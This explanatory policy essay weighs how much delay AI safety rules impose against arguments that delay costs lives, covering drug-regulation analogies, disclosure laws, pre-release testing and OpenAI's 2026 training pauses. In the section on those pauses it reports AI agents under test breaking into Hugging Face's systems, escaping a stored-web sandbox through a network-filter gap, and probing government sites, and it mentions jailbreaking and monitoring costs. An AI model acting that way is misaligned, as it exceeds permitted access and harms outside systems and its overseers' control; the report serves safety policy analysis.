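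AI Now also wants developers to prove that their systems are useful, a requirement that FDA-style safety proposals for AI often omit. Such proof would also help settle the invisible graveyard argument, because its proponents need an estimate of A, the deaths that a technology would avert each year. At present they often have to rely on developers' promises.

Carpenter himself is more cautious. He points out that drug regulation depends on conditions that took about a century to develop: an identifiable product and maker, harms that researchers can count, and experiments that the regulator can observe. He doubts that AI meets these conditions yet, but thinks it is too early to give up on approval. Governments could begin with registration and reporting, then use what they learn to decide whether to go further. He expects AI rules to be easier to reverse than drug rules, because no network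 of laboratories, professions and companies has yet formed around AI rules.

### Where AI models differ from drugs

| | Drug | Frontier AI model | Effect on the case for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at risk | Mostly patients who take it | Anyone, including non-users | Strengthens it |
| Worst outcome | Many casualties, then withdrawal | Possibly extinction | Strengthens it |
| Uses | One or a few diseases | Thousands | Weakens it |
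| Product | A fixed molecule | Software that people can copy and alter | Weakens it |
| Measuring the danger | Clinical trials | No accepted test for loss of control | Makes approval harder to run, but the danger is no smaller |

A patient who takes an experimental drug mostly risks their own life. This is why the AIDS protesters had a strong case, and why a 2018 American "right to try" law lets some terminally ill patients take unapproved medicines. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an AI model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers, because the patients there never accepted the risk. The developer would earn the revenue while others bore most of the harm, so it would have too little reason to be careful. Drugs can also harm people who never chose to take them, as thalidomide harmed unborn children, but with AI such harm could reach everyone.

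A regulator can't undo the deaths a bad drug has caused, but it can prevent more by withdrawing the drug. Javorsky asks how anyone would recall bytes. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't retrieve copies that people have downloaded. With drugs, a mistaken approval is easier to discover and correct than a mistaken refusal. The reverse is true if an AI model could cause extinction, because no one would be left to correct the approval, whereas a regulator that refused a safe model could approve it later, though too late for those who had died in the meantime. This is a powerful reason for caution about models that might cause a catastrophe, but not for holding back the many AI products that couldn't.

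It also raises doubts about placing the check just before sale. Carpenter notes that a failed drug goes unused, but that someone could steal an unreleased model and misuse it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a December 2026 proposal, would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers.

Chilson argues that the more uses a general model has, the more is lost by blocking it. Having many uses also makes proof of usefulness much harder to define. A trial can show whether a drug lowers blood pressure, but no trial can cover everything people might do with a general model. AI Now therefore thinks the FDA's methods fit specific applications best, and the FDA already uses them that way. *Certified Safe* (2024), which urges governments to consider approval rules for frontier AI, notes that the FDA has approved more than 800 medical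 devices that use AI. For general models, a regulator could check only for specified dangers and let buyers judge usefulness, which would be closer to the American drug law of 1938 than to the efficacy rule of 1962.

The regulator would still have to define what it was regulating. Developers can cheaply adapt an existing model by training a small set of additional numbers, and it is unclear whether the result is a new product. Requiring approval for every adaptation would leave the regulator with too many models to examine properly, but exempting them all could let a dangerous version escape review. The problem arises even when review is voluntary. Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that, in July 2026, it was still uncertain which models would count as frontier models under the American government's voluntary scheme.

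Measurement is probably the most serious difficulty. Drug regulators know most of the side effects to look for and can count them. For a known side effect, the calculation is simple:

**Expected harm = expected number of cases × average harm per case**

The antibiotic chloramphenicol killed one in 25,000 to 50,000 patients, so treating a million people would kill 20 to 40. Nobody has comparable figures for a catastrophe caused by loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Carpenter warns against assuming that the worst harm so far is the worst possible. He suggests that regulators work through detailed scenarios, as armies do in war games, but adds that imagining the end of the world does not by itself justify the strictest rule.

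Medicine often uses substitute measures, such as whether a tumour shrinks, when the outcome that matters would take too long to observe. Carpenter thinks jailbreaking, which means getting round a model's safeguards with carefully chosen requests, might serve a similar purpose. In research he cites, one AI model often broke through another's safeguards in fewer than twenty attempts. Such a test is quick and its results can be counted, but it measures how easily people can misuse a model, not whether the model would escape control. Even in medicine, substitute measures can mislead, as they did with the cancer drug Avastin.

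Without a good test, an AI regulator might demand proof that no developer can supply, which would delay approval indefinitely. It might also approve a dangerous model because the available tests revealed no problems.

### Whether an AI regulator would delay too much

Deaths caused by delaying an AI model would be even harder to trace than deaths caused by delaying a drug, because years of research and clinical trials could separate the model from a cure it helped produce. Officials would therefore risk little blame for delay, so in this respect an AI regulator would have at least as much reason as the FDA to be slow.

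Other pressures would push an AI regulator towards leniency. Drug companies hesitate to criticise the agency that reviews their products, but AI companies lobby openly. Javorsky reports that the number of groups lobbying on AI in Washington rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023. Politicians also worry about foreign competitors. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* reports that in June 2026 Senator Ted Cruz wanted Congress to address catastrophic risk "without ceding ground to China".

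These pressures affected the order that Hassett had described, a draft of which gave officials 90 days to review new models before release. According to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*, President Trump withdrew the draft hours before the planned signing, after his former AI adviser David Sacks warned that it would slow innovation. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the version he signed in June asks companies to submit their most powerful models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. So far, American politics has produced less review than officials first planned, but this is weak evidence of how an agency would behave once it could refuse a model.

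Such an agency might also come under the industry's influence. The FDA gets an estimated 47 percent of its budget from fees that companies pay. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, although none of the 11 voting members of its advisory committee had agreed that the evidence showed it worked. A congressional investigation found that the agency had collaborated too closely with the drug's maker. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July 2026 that the AI industry and the administration could soon agree on a body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Such a body would have less reason than the FDA to delay its members' products, though its largest members might welcome rules that slowed smaller rivals.

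International competition does not always weaken standards. European countries long had looser drug rules than the United States, and Carpenter points out that they moved towards American strictness, not the other way round. A foreign drug company must satisfy the FDA to sell to Americans, but a government that wants AI for its armed forces has no such reason to accept another country's rules.

Public opinion could also quickly turn an AI regulator from too lenient to too strict after a disaster. In a 2025 Gallup poll cited in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, 80 percent of American adults put rules for AI safety and data security ahead of fast innovation. A serious accident could turn that preference into strict law, much as the 1937 poisonings led to the drug law of 1938.

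### The example of nuclear power

Civilian nuclear power is the standard example of a useful technology that precaution held back. Proponents of the invisible graveyard argument cite it to show that over-caution is not unique to the FDA. Javorsky, who supports approval rules, accepts much of this account. She writes that regulators became excessively strict after accidents such as Chernobyl in 1986, and that this is partly why the world has too little nuclear power, which is about 600 times less deadly than oil for the same amount of electricity. The invisible graveyard would include people who died from the pollution of power plants that ran in place of reactors.

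The example shows that fear of a visible accident can lead a society to accept a more dangerous substitute, but it is less clear how much of the damage the rules did. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the end of the 1970s, well before Chernobyl, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. France also licenses its reactors, yet it gets most of its electricity from them. Nuclear power achieved its low death rate under strict rules, so the rate can't show that they were unnecessary.

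Javorsky draws a different lesson from the history, that early, moderate rules might have prevented the accidents that led to excessive rules. The comparison with oil also leaves out nuclear war, which is a closer parallel to an AI catastrophe than a reactor accident.

Supporters of AI regulation use the nuclear example too. Reason reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission "a great analogy" for the AI agency he had in mind. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would copy the way the US government sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards. Under such a system, a program that reads scans would face few requirements, while a model that could help make biological weapons would face many. Most of AI's medical benefits would then not have to wait for approval, provided that someone can measure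 which models are dangerous. The framework would give government agencies six months to publish the hazard scale.

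## How much delay AI safety rules impose

A rule's delay, D, is only the extra time that the rule causes, so a two-month test that the developer would have run anyway adds nothing to D. The estimates below assume that each measure works as planned.

| Measure | Likely D | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure laws in California, New York and the EU | A few days at most for each model | Clear legal texts, but no measurements of their effect |
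| Compulsory testing before release | Zero to three months for each model that passes | A few release timelines and two government review periods |
| OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 | Up to 25 days for parts of its work, probably less for the industry | Good on dates, poor on what the pauses held up |
| Agreed limits on capability | Zero to several years | None until developers set the limits |
| Delaying superintelligence to 2040 | 10 to 13 years, if it would otherwise arrive between 2027 and 2030 | Forecasts only |

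### Disclosure laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, but can do so the day they release it. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law requires no waiting period or official approval before release, so it directly causes almost no delay.

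New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The bill legislators first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That could have caused long delays whenever a developer was unsure how a court would judge the risk. Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's, though developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the New York and California laws, and SB 315 in Illinois, as transparency legislation.

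Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models, which the law presumes to be those trained using more than 10^25 operations, must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and protect the models against theft. The European Commission has been able to fine violators since August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it give the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time they release a model, or in some cases up to 15 working days later, and can release the model without waiting for an answer. However, the Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market after its release.

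Large developers already do much of what these laws demand. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets the Californian and European rules. It overlaps with the company's older *Preparedness Framework*, an internal policy that goes beyond the law in places. Under the older policy, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. The European rules add some recurring work, but this work continues while customers use the model. OpenAI must reconsider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

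Estimates of compliance costs are scarce. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting the AI Act's requirements for a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth €170,000. Checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. The estimate does not cover the duties for general-purpose models. If a developer of those models employed 20 people on compliance at $500,000 each, it would spend $10 million a year, a few percent of the cost of a frontier model. This would delay the model only if the same people would otherwise have been building it.

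### Products that reached Europe late

Critics of AI regulation often point to AI products that Europeans received months after Americans. The best-known cases involve privacy and competition law.

| Product | Delay in the EU | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Two months after Google offered it in 180 other countries in May 2023 | Privacy |
| Meta's assistant Meta AI | Nine months after Meta halted its European plans in June 2024 | Privacy |
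| Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for phones and computers | Five months after its American release in October 2024, on iPhones | Competition |

Action by Italy's privacy regulator also led to ChatGPT being unavailable in the country for about four weeks in 2023. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models could not have directly caused any of these delays, because they did not apply until August 2025. It is less clear which law led Meta to withhold Llama models that could process images from European users in 2024, because the company blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, which could refer to several laws.

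These cases are therefore poor evidence of how much delay AI safety rules have caused so far. But they show that a company unsure whether a product is legal may hold it back for months, even if no regulator has banned it. An AI safety law with vague standards could have the same effect, even if it required no waiting period.

### Testing before release

Developers test their models before releasing them even where no law requires it, but the time they spend varies widely. OpenAI spent about six months on testing and safety work for GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had given some testers less than a week with its reasoning model o3. A legal minimum testing period would have added almost nothing to GPT-4's schedule but could have added weeks to o3's.

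Long tests need not postpone a release by their full length, because only tests that have to wait for the finished model add to the delay, D. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* records that more than 100 outside testers had access to GPT-4o for several months before OpenAI launched it in 2024. They worked on versions from different stages of training, so much of the testing took place while OpenAI was still building the model.

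The clearest recent case is Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. On 7 August, the company determined that Astra might have a critical level of cyber capability. According to TechSpot, it then slowed the release. By 1 September, it had run further evaluations and concluded that the model did meet the threshold, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines as the ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The model was on the market by 11 September (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*), at most 35 days after the initial finding. The additional testing and safeguards probably delayed Astra by less than that, because OpenAI would have needed some of the time anyway.

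Governments have considered review periods of similar length. President Trump's order allows up to 30 days for voluntary review, and the withdrawn draft allowed 90. A review would delay release by its full length if the developer submitted a finished model and did nothing else while it waited, but it could cause no delay if the developer used that time to run its own tests and prepare its servers.

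In June 2026, Amodei proposed requiring such tests. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can keep an unsafe aircraft out of service. Anthropic had previously supported only transparency laws, because nobody knew which risks would appear or how to test for them. Amodei thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules.

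His list of requirements does not say how long the tests may take. The delay has two parts:

**Average delay = extra testing time + (probability of failing × time needed to fix the model)**

Suppose the tests add one month, and one model in ten fails and needs another six months of work. The average delay is then 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.6 months. A shortage of qualified testers would make developers wait longer, although they could pay for more testers, as drug companies do through their fees to the FDA. The delay could have no clear end for a danger that testers cannot yet measure, such as loss of control.

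### OpenAI's pauses

The most precise figures for delay come from a developer's own decisions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response. OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then restored these functions one workload at a time. It also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

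The two-week figure understates how much work stopped and for how long. When OpenAI published the post, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and so were many Astra workloads that did not yet meet the new security standards. But other research continued, and Astra reached customers within four weeks. Outsiders cannot tell how much sooner Astra would have come out otherwise.

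A second pause followed in September, after an agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company first stopped the affected training run and later extended the halt to all training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, or 11 days. The pause was shorter for work that stopped only when the halt was extended.

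OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown weaknesses in the company's defences and a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. Attackers could have exploited the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems, so the pause had some benefit outside the company.

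The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described the September pause as the second in three months. If OpenAI kept pausing for 25 days every three months, it would lose about 100 days a year. But two incidents are too few to establish a rate, and the company has since changed its safeguards.

Some of the new safeguards add delay continuously. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the system covered an entire 90-day training run and OpenAI could not add chips, the run would take about 18 days longer. This is an upper limit because monitoring applies only to the part of the work in which a model generates output. False alarms should cause less delay. According to Fortune (2026), staff have 30 minutes to establish that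 an alert is false before they must pause the run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposes requiring developers to document the safety of each frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. This would cause delay unless staff can write the documents while the model is still training.

A pause at one company delays the whole industry less than it delays that company, because its rivals keep working. In August, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that an outside group later found Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. A hospital that wanted a better model in September could buy one from another company. This is one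 reason OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped the whole industry would slow down, as Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports. If every developer slowed down, customers would have no such substitutes, so D would be larger than for a pause of the same length at one company.

### How much progress fits into a month

A month's delay holds back more progress when AI is improving quickly. One measure of improvement is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage of training and before reinforcement learning. In November 2026 OpenAI published the figures for 13 of its models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a study from the AI testing organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year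 afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

At that speed, 25 days bring as much improvement as about six months did before 2026. But if OpenAI's pauses delayed a cure at all, the delay was at most about 25 days, not six months, however much research the company would have done in that time. The invisible graveyard argument is about the people who die while a technology is late, and their number depends on how many days late it is.

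Measures of what models can do also show faster progress, though less dramatically. METR estimates the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length has recently doubled about every three and a half months, compared with an earlier estimate of seven. During a one-month delay, the longest tasks users' models can complete are about 18 percent shorter than they would otherwise be at the faster rate, and about 9 percent shorter at the slower rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration in one of its four metrics, which tested whether models could write working code within five attempts and without outside tools.

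The sevenfold figure may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a more ordinary explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. The post treats this as the default explanation, not an established fact. Two general indexes of capability show no matching jump. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in December that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, which would explain the mismatch.

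If gw is right, the episode also matters for estimates of D, because it suggests that a pause in training that lets research continue might delay later models by less than the length of the pause. Researchers kept making discoveries while OpenAI's pretraining was stuck, and the company recovered much of the lost ground within months. A pause that also stopped research would be harder to make up.

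### Limits on capability

At the end of November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. As *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains, they wanted the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but left open both the threshold and the way to pass the check. Nobody can yet estimate D for this plan, although it is possible to work out what it would depend on:

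**Delay = time needed to prove the safeguards − time needed to reach the limit**

A limit delays AI more when progress is faster, and not at all if developers prove their safeguards before they reach it. Suppose developers set the first limit at a pretraining loss 0.05 below that of today's best model and need a year to prove their safeguards. At the pace of 2026, they would reach the limit in about four months and then wait eight. At the earlier pace, they would need more than two years to reach it, so the safeguards would be ready in time and the limit would cause no delay.

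Pachocki had suggested defining the limits by pretraining loss, together with other measurements. Laws such as SB 53 instead use the amount of computing used to train a model, which is a weaker indicator of its abilities once developers find more efficient methods. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought loss was a much better basis than computing, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

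Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Two OpenAI models support the first point. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a general index of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The two models came out 11 months apart, and a limit on loss alone would not have slowed that advance.

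Lorica also repeats Anthropic's warning that companies waiting at a limit could use the time to find better training methods, then advance quickly once they were allowed to continue. Both effects make D smaller than the official waiting time. They may also reduce the safety benefit of the limit, so neither opponents nor proponents of the plan can assume that it would cause a long delay or provide a long period of safety.

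### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

The AI Futures Project's plan would cause by far the largest delay of any measure in the table, though how long the delay would be depends on when superintelligence would otherwise arrive. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that if current trends continued for "a year or two longer", they would probably produce a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If that also meant superintelligence, it would arrive in 2027 or 2028 and D would be 12 or 13 years.

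Under the plan, people would keep receiving more capable AI systems until 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Companies in several countries would advance slowly and disclose everything except their models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to copy a model. A cure that needed only moderately better AI than today's might be delayed by two or three years, while one that needed superintelligence would be delayed by the full 12. Applying D = 12 to every death that AI might avert would therefore overstate how many deaths the delay would cause.

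The plan also requires a deal among the major powers, with checks that the United States and China are both complying. Another author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought the plan was worth recommending even if the audience would probably not listen. If the plan has a one percent chance of adoption, the expected delay is 0.01 × 12 years, or about 44 days, which is still longer than OpenAI's two pauses combined. The low probability matters for estimating how much delay AI safety policies will cause, but not for judging whether the plan is a good one, since it reduces the expected benefits in the same proportion.

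### Chips, power and other causes of delay

Safety rules are one of several reasons AI arrives late. Siddiqui reports that in September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity. People who wanted the service had to wait, though no regulator was involved. Electricity is another constraint. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that about a fifth of planned data centre projects risked delays unless grid problems were solved.

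When several things hold up a model at once, only the slowest determines its release date. If a developer has to wait six months for a data centre and can finish a two-month safety test in the meantime, the test adds nothing to D. But monitoring uses the computing power that is already short. A chip shortage therefore reduces the delay that some rules cause and increases the delay from others.

### Indirect delay

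A rule can also slow AI by changing which companies enter the market and what they build. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) argues that the cost of safety measures such as OpenAI's makes it harder for new companies to compete and lengthens the time between releases. Current American laws largely avoid this problem by applying only above certain thresholds. A chip that performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need roughly 70 million hours to reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, the computing alone would cost about $140 million. A startup that can spend that much can probably afford to write a safety report, although it may not be able to afford continuous monitoring on OpenAI's scale.

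Stricter rules would place a greater burden on developers that publish their models' weights, because they cannot monitor or switch off downloaded copies. A requirement to do either would add some cost for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but would effectively ban releasing the weights. Researchers who depend on adapting such models would then have to pay for a closed alternative or do without, and for them the delay D might be permanent.

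The best evidence that digital regulation can discourage new products comes from European privacy law. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022), a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's app store, found that the General Data Protection Regulation led about a third of available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half after the law took effect. The missing apps resemble the drugs that companies never developed after 1962, and their value is just as hard to estimate. But the privacy law applied to almost every small app developer, while the main duties in SB 53 apply to a handful of large companies. This difference suggests that a rule's breadth may matter more for indirect delay than its strictness.

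Differences between state laws add work and could add delay. A developer that serves the whole United States will have to report some incidents to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. It can meet both deadlines by always reporting within 72 hours, so this difference adds paperwork but hardly any delay. Compulsory tests could delay a release much longer. If three states each required their own 30-day test of the finished model, a developer could run the tests at the same time and finish in 30 days, but it would need 90 days if each state required the previous state's results first. A single national test would remove that risk if it replaced the state tests.

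## How proponents count the lives lost to delay

Proponents calculate the lives lost to delay by multiplying the length of the delay by the number of deaths the technology would avert each year. They estimate that annual number by counting every death in the world, projecting how much AI would speed up medical research, or converting lost economic growth into lives.

### Counting every death

Ritchie and Mathieu (2023) put deaths in 2025 at 63 million, or about 173,000 a day, in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, a page they still update. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy*, a paper from the Global Burden of Disease study, estimates 60.1 million deaths in 2023, or 165,000 a day. Bostrom uses 170,000 a day. Some writers use 150,000, which is now too low because it comes to only 55 million a year.

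If AI could prevent nearly all of these deaths, each day of delay would result in about that many preventable deaths. Bostrom makes "nearly all" precise by supposing that rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07 percent, that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that rate, 5.7 million of the world's 8.2 billion people would still die each year, so A would be about 57 million.

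The figure of 680 million deaths for a ten-year pause comes from Matthew Barnett, who writes in favour of accelerating AI. He gave it in the comments on his February 2025 post *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, on an effective altruism forum. He expected annual deaths to rise from about 63 million to 74 million by 2035, and took 68 million as the average. Ten years at that rate gives 680 million deaths, or 8.3 percent of the world's population.

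That is a reasonable forecast of how many people will die in ten years. For all of them to count as victims of the pause, four things must be true:

- AI can cure or prevent every cause of death, including accidents, violence and old age.
- The cures arrive together with the AI.
- They reach everyone at once, in poor countries as well as rich ones.
- Nobody would find them during the pause by other means.

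The two assumptions about timing matter less than they seem to. Suppose the cures take 15 years to develop once the AI exists. A ten-year pause then delays them from year 15 to year 25, and the toll is the people who die between those years. That toll would be at least as large, because Ritchie and Mathieu expect annual deaths to keep rising as the world's population ages. A slow rollout also moves the losses to later years without reducing them, as long as the pause postpones the whole rollout by ten years. The toll falls if some of the work can continue during the pause, since k is then less than one.

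The other two assumptions affect the total directly. If AI could avert only half of all deaths, the toll would be 340 million. If ordinary research would have found the same cures by year 20, the toll would cover five years of deaths instead of ten.

The 680 million also include people who do not exist yet. At the 2023 rate, about 47 million children under five would die during the decade, most of them born after the pause began. Anyone who counts only the interests of people already alive would have to leave out the children born after that point.

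A year later, Barnett (2026) gave a larger figure in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, writing that a decade of delay would mean the deaths of "nearly a billion people" whom faster medical advances might have saved. The earlier figure is better, because the new one would require almost 100 million deaths a year, far more than the 74 million he had expected for 2035.

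In a reply to a reader of the 2026 essay, Barnett also doubted that better medical AI alone would reverse ageing or cure cancer. He argued that medicine depends on other industries. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because nobody could yet liquefy helium on a large scale. He expects much more from general-purpose AI agents. If he is right, rules that hold back those agents would cause most of the deaths from delay, and a rule that delayed only narrow medical AI would cause far fewer.

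### Projecting faster science

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicts that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He does not assume that death disappears when powerful AI arrives.

He estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks AI could increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. The same few scientists often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Scientists could also have made many of them sooner. They had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Most of the discoveries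 do not depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue many at once.

Amodei doubts that a hundred years of progress could fit into one year. Cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. He is less worried about clinical trials, because he thinks they are slow mostly when a drug barely works and researchers need thousands of patients to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the Covid-19 mRNA vaccines in nine months, and he allows about a year for each new drug.

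He says himself that the tenfold speed-up is a guess, and he heads an AI company. The history of CRISPR is weaker evidence than it looks. It is easy to see in hindsight which bacterial oddity deserved attention, but scientists in the 1980s had many others to choose from, and cleverer scientists might have spent those years studying the wrong ones.

Amodei gives no death toll. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, summarises the cures he expects: prevention and treatment of nearly all infectious and inherited diseases, and the elimination of most cancers. One way to turn the speed-up into a number is to assume that each year of compressed progress would do as much good as an average year since 1950. Between 1950 and 2023, according to the Global Burden of Disease study, the world's death rate fell by 66.6 percent after adjustment for the age of the population. That is about 1.5 percent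 a year, so:

**Share of deaths remaining = (1 − 0.015)^(years of progress)**

After 50 years of progress, 47 percent of deaths would remain, and after 100 years, 22 percent. Out of 60 million deaths a year, AI would therefore avert 32 million or 47 million each year. A one-year delay would lose roughly one year of that benefit, less a tenth, because human scientists would make one year of progress in the time AI would have made ten. That comes to 30 to 40 million lives, lost gradually over the period in which the cures would have arrived.

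This estimate is probably too high for biology alone, because cleaner water, better food and higher incomes also contributed to the fall in mortality since 1950. It could be too low if AI finds treatments for ageing, which medicine has never had.

Amodei expects people to live much longer. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes his argument that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so another doubling to 150 would be "on trend". Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That’s Good* (2026) puts the rise at about a quarter of a year each year, which would bring life expectancy to 91 by 2100 and to 150 only in the twenty-fourth century. The blog regards even that as almost certainly a fantasy.

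Adding years is the safer way to extend the trend. Much of the twentieth century's gain came from saving children, and medicine cannot repeat that gain because children under five now account for only 8 percent of deaths. A compressed century would then add about 25 years rather than 75 to the average life.

### Turning lost growth into lives

Barnett also expects AI to make people much richer. Since people in rich countries tend to live longer, slower growth could cost lives even if it delayed no medicine. The simplest conversion uses the link between income and mortality:

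**Extra deaths a year = deaths a year × loss of income × sensitivity of deaths to income**

Suppose, with invented figures, that AI adds one percentage point to annual growth and a rule delays this boost by a year. Income in every later year is then about 1 percent lower than it would have been. If deaths rise by 0.2 percent for each 1 percent of income lost, the rule causes 63 million annual deaths × 0.002 = 126,000 extra deaths a year, or 1.26 million over ten years. The total keeps growing until the economy catches up, so it depends heavily on the number of years counted.

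How much death rates fall as income rises is hard to measure. Rich countries also have schools, sewers and competent governments, and healthy people earn more than sick ones, so a simple comparison between countries exaggerates the effect of income itself. The number of deaths also depends on who loses the income. Amodei puts output per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and an extra dollar probably prevents more deaths in the poorer place.

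Economists can also convert money into lives with the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death, together they pay $10 million to save one expected life. At that value, a delay that cost the world $1 trillion would be as bad as 100,000 deaths. Mulligan used $2.1 million for people who died of Covid-19, which would make the same delay as bad as about 476,000 deaths.

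These figures convert lost money into the number of lives people would consider worth as much. They don't predict deaths, since most of the money might have gone on holidays or larger houses. The exchange rate changes as people become richer. Bostrom cites work by the economists Hall and Jones, who found that extra spending then matters less to people while extra years of life keep their value. Richer people would therefore pay more to save a life, so a loss of $1 trillion would convert into fewer lives.

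Adding lives lost through slower economic growth to lives lost through late cures can count the same death twice. Higher income prevents deaths partly because it pays for medicine. New medicines also raise income, because companies sell them and healthier people can work. If an estimate already includes every death in the world, adding deaths from slower growth counts them again. The estimate of 30 to 40 million has a similar problem, because the fall in death rates since 1950 already includes the effects of growth.

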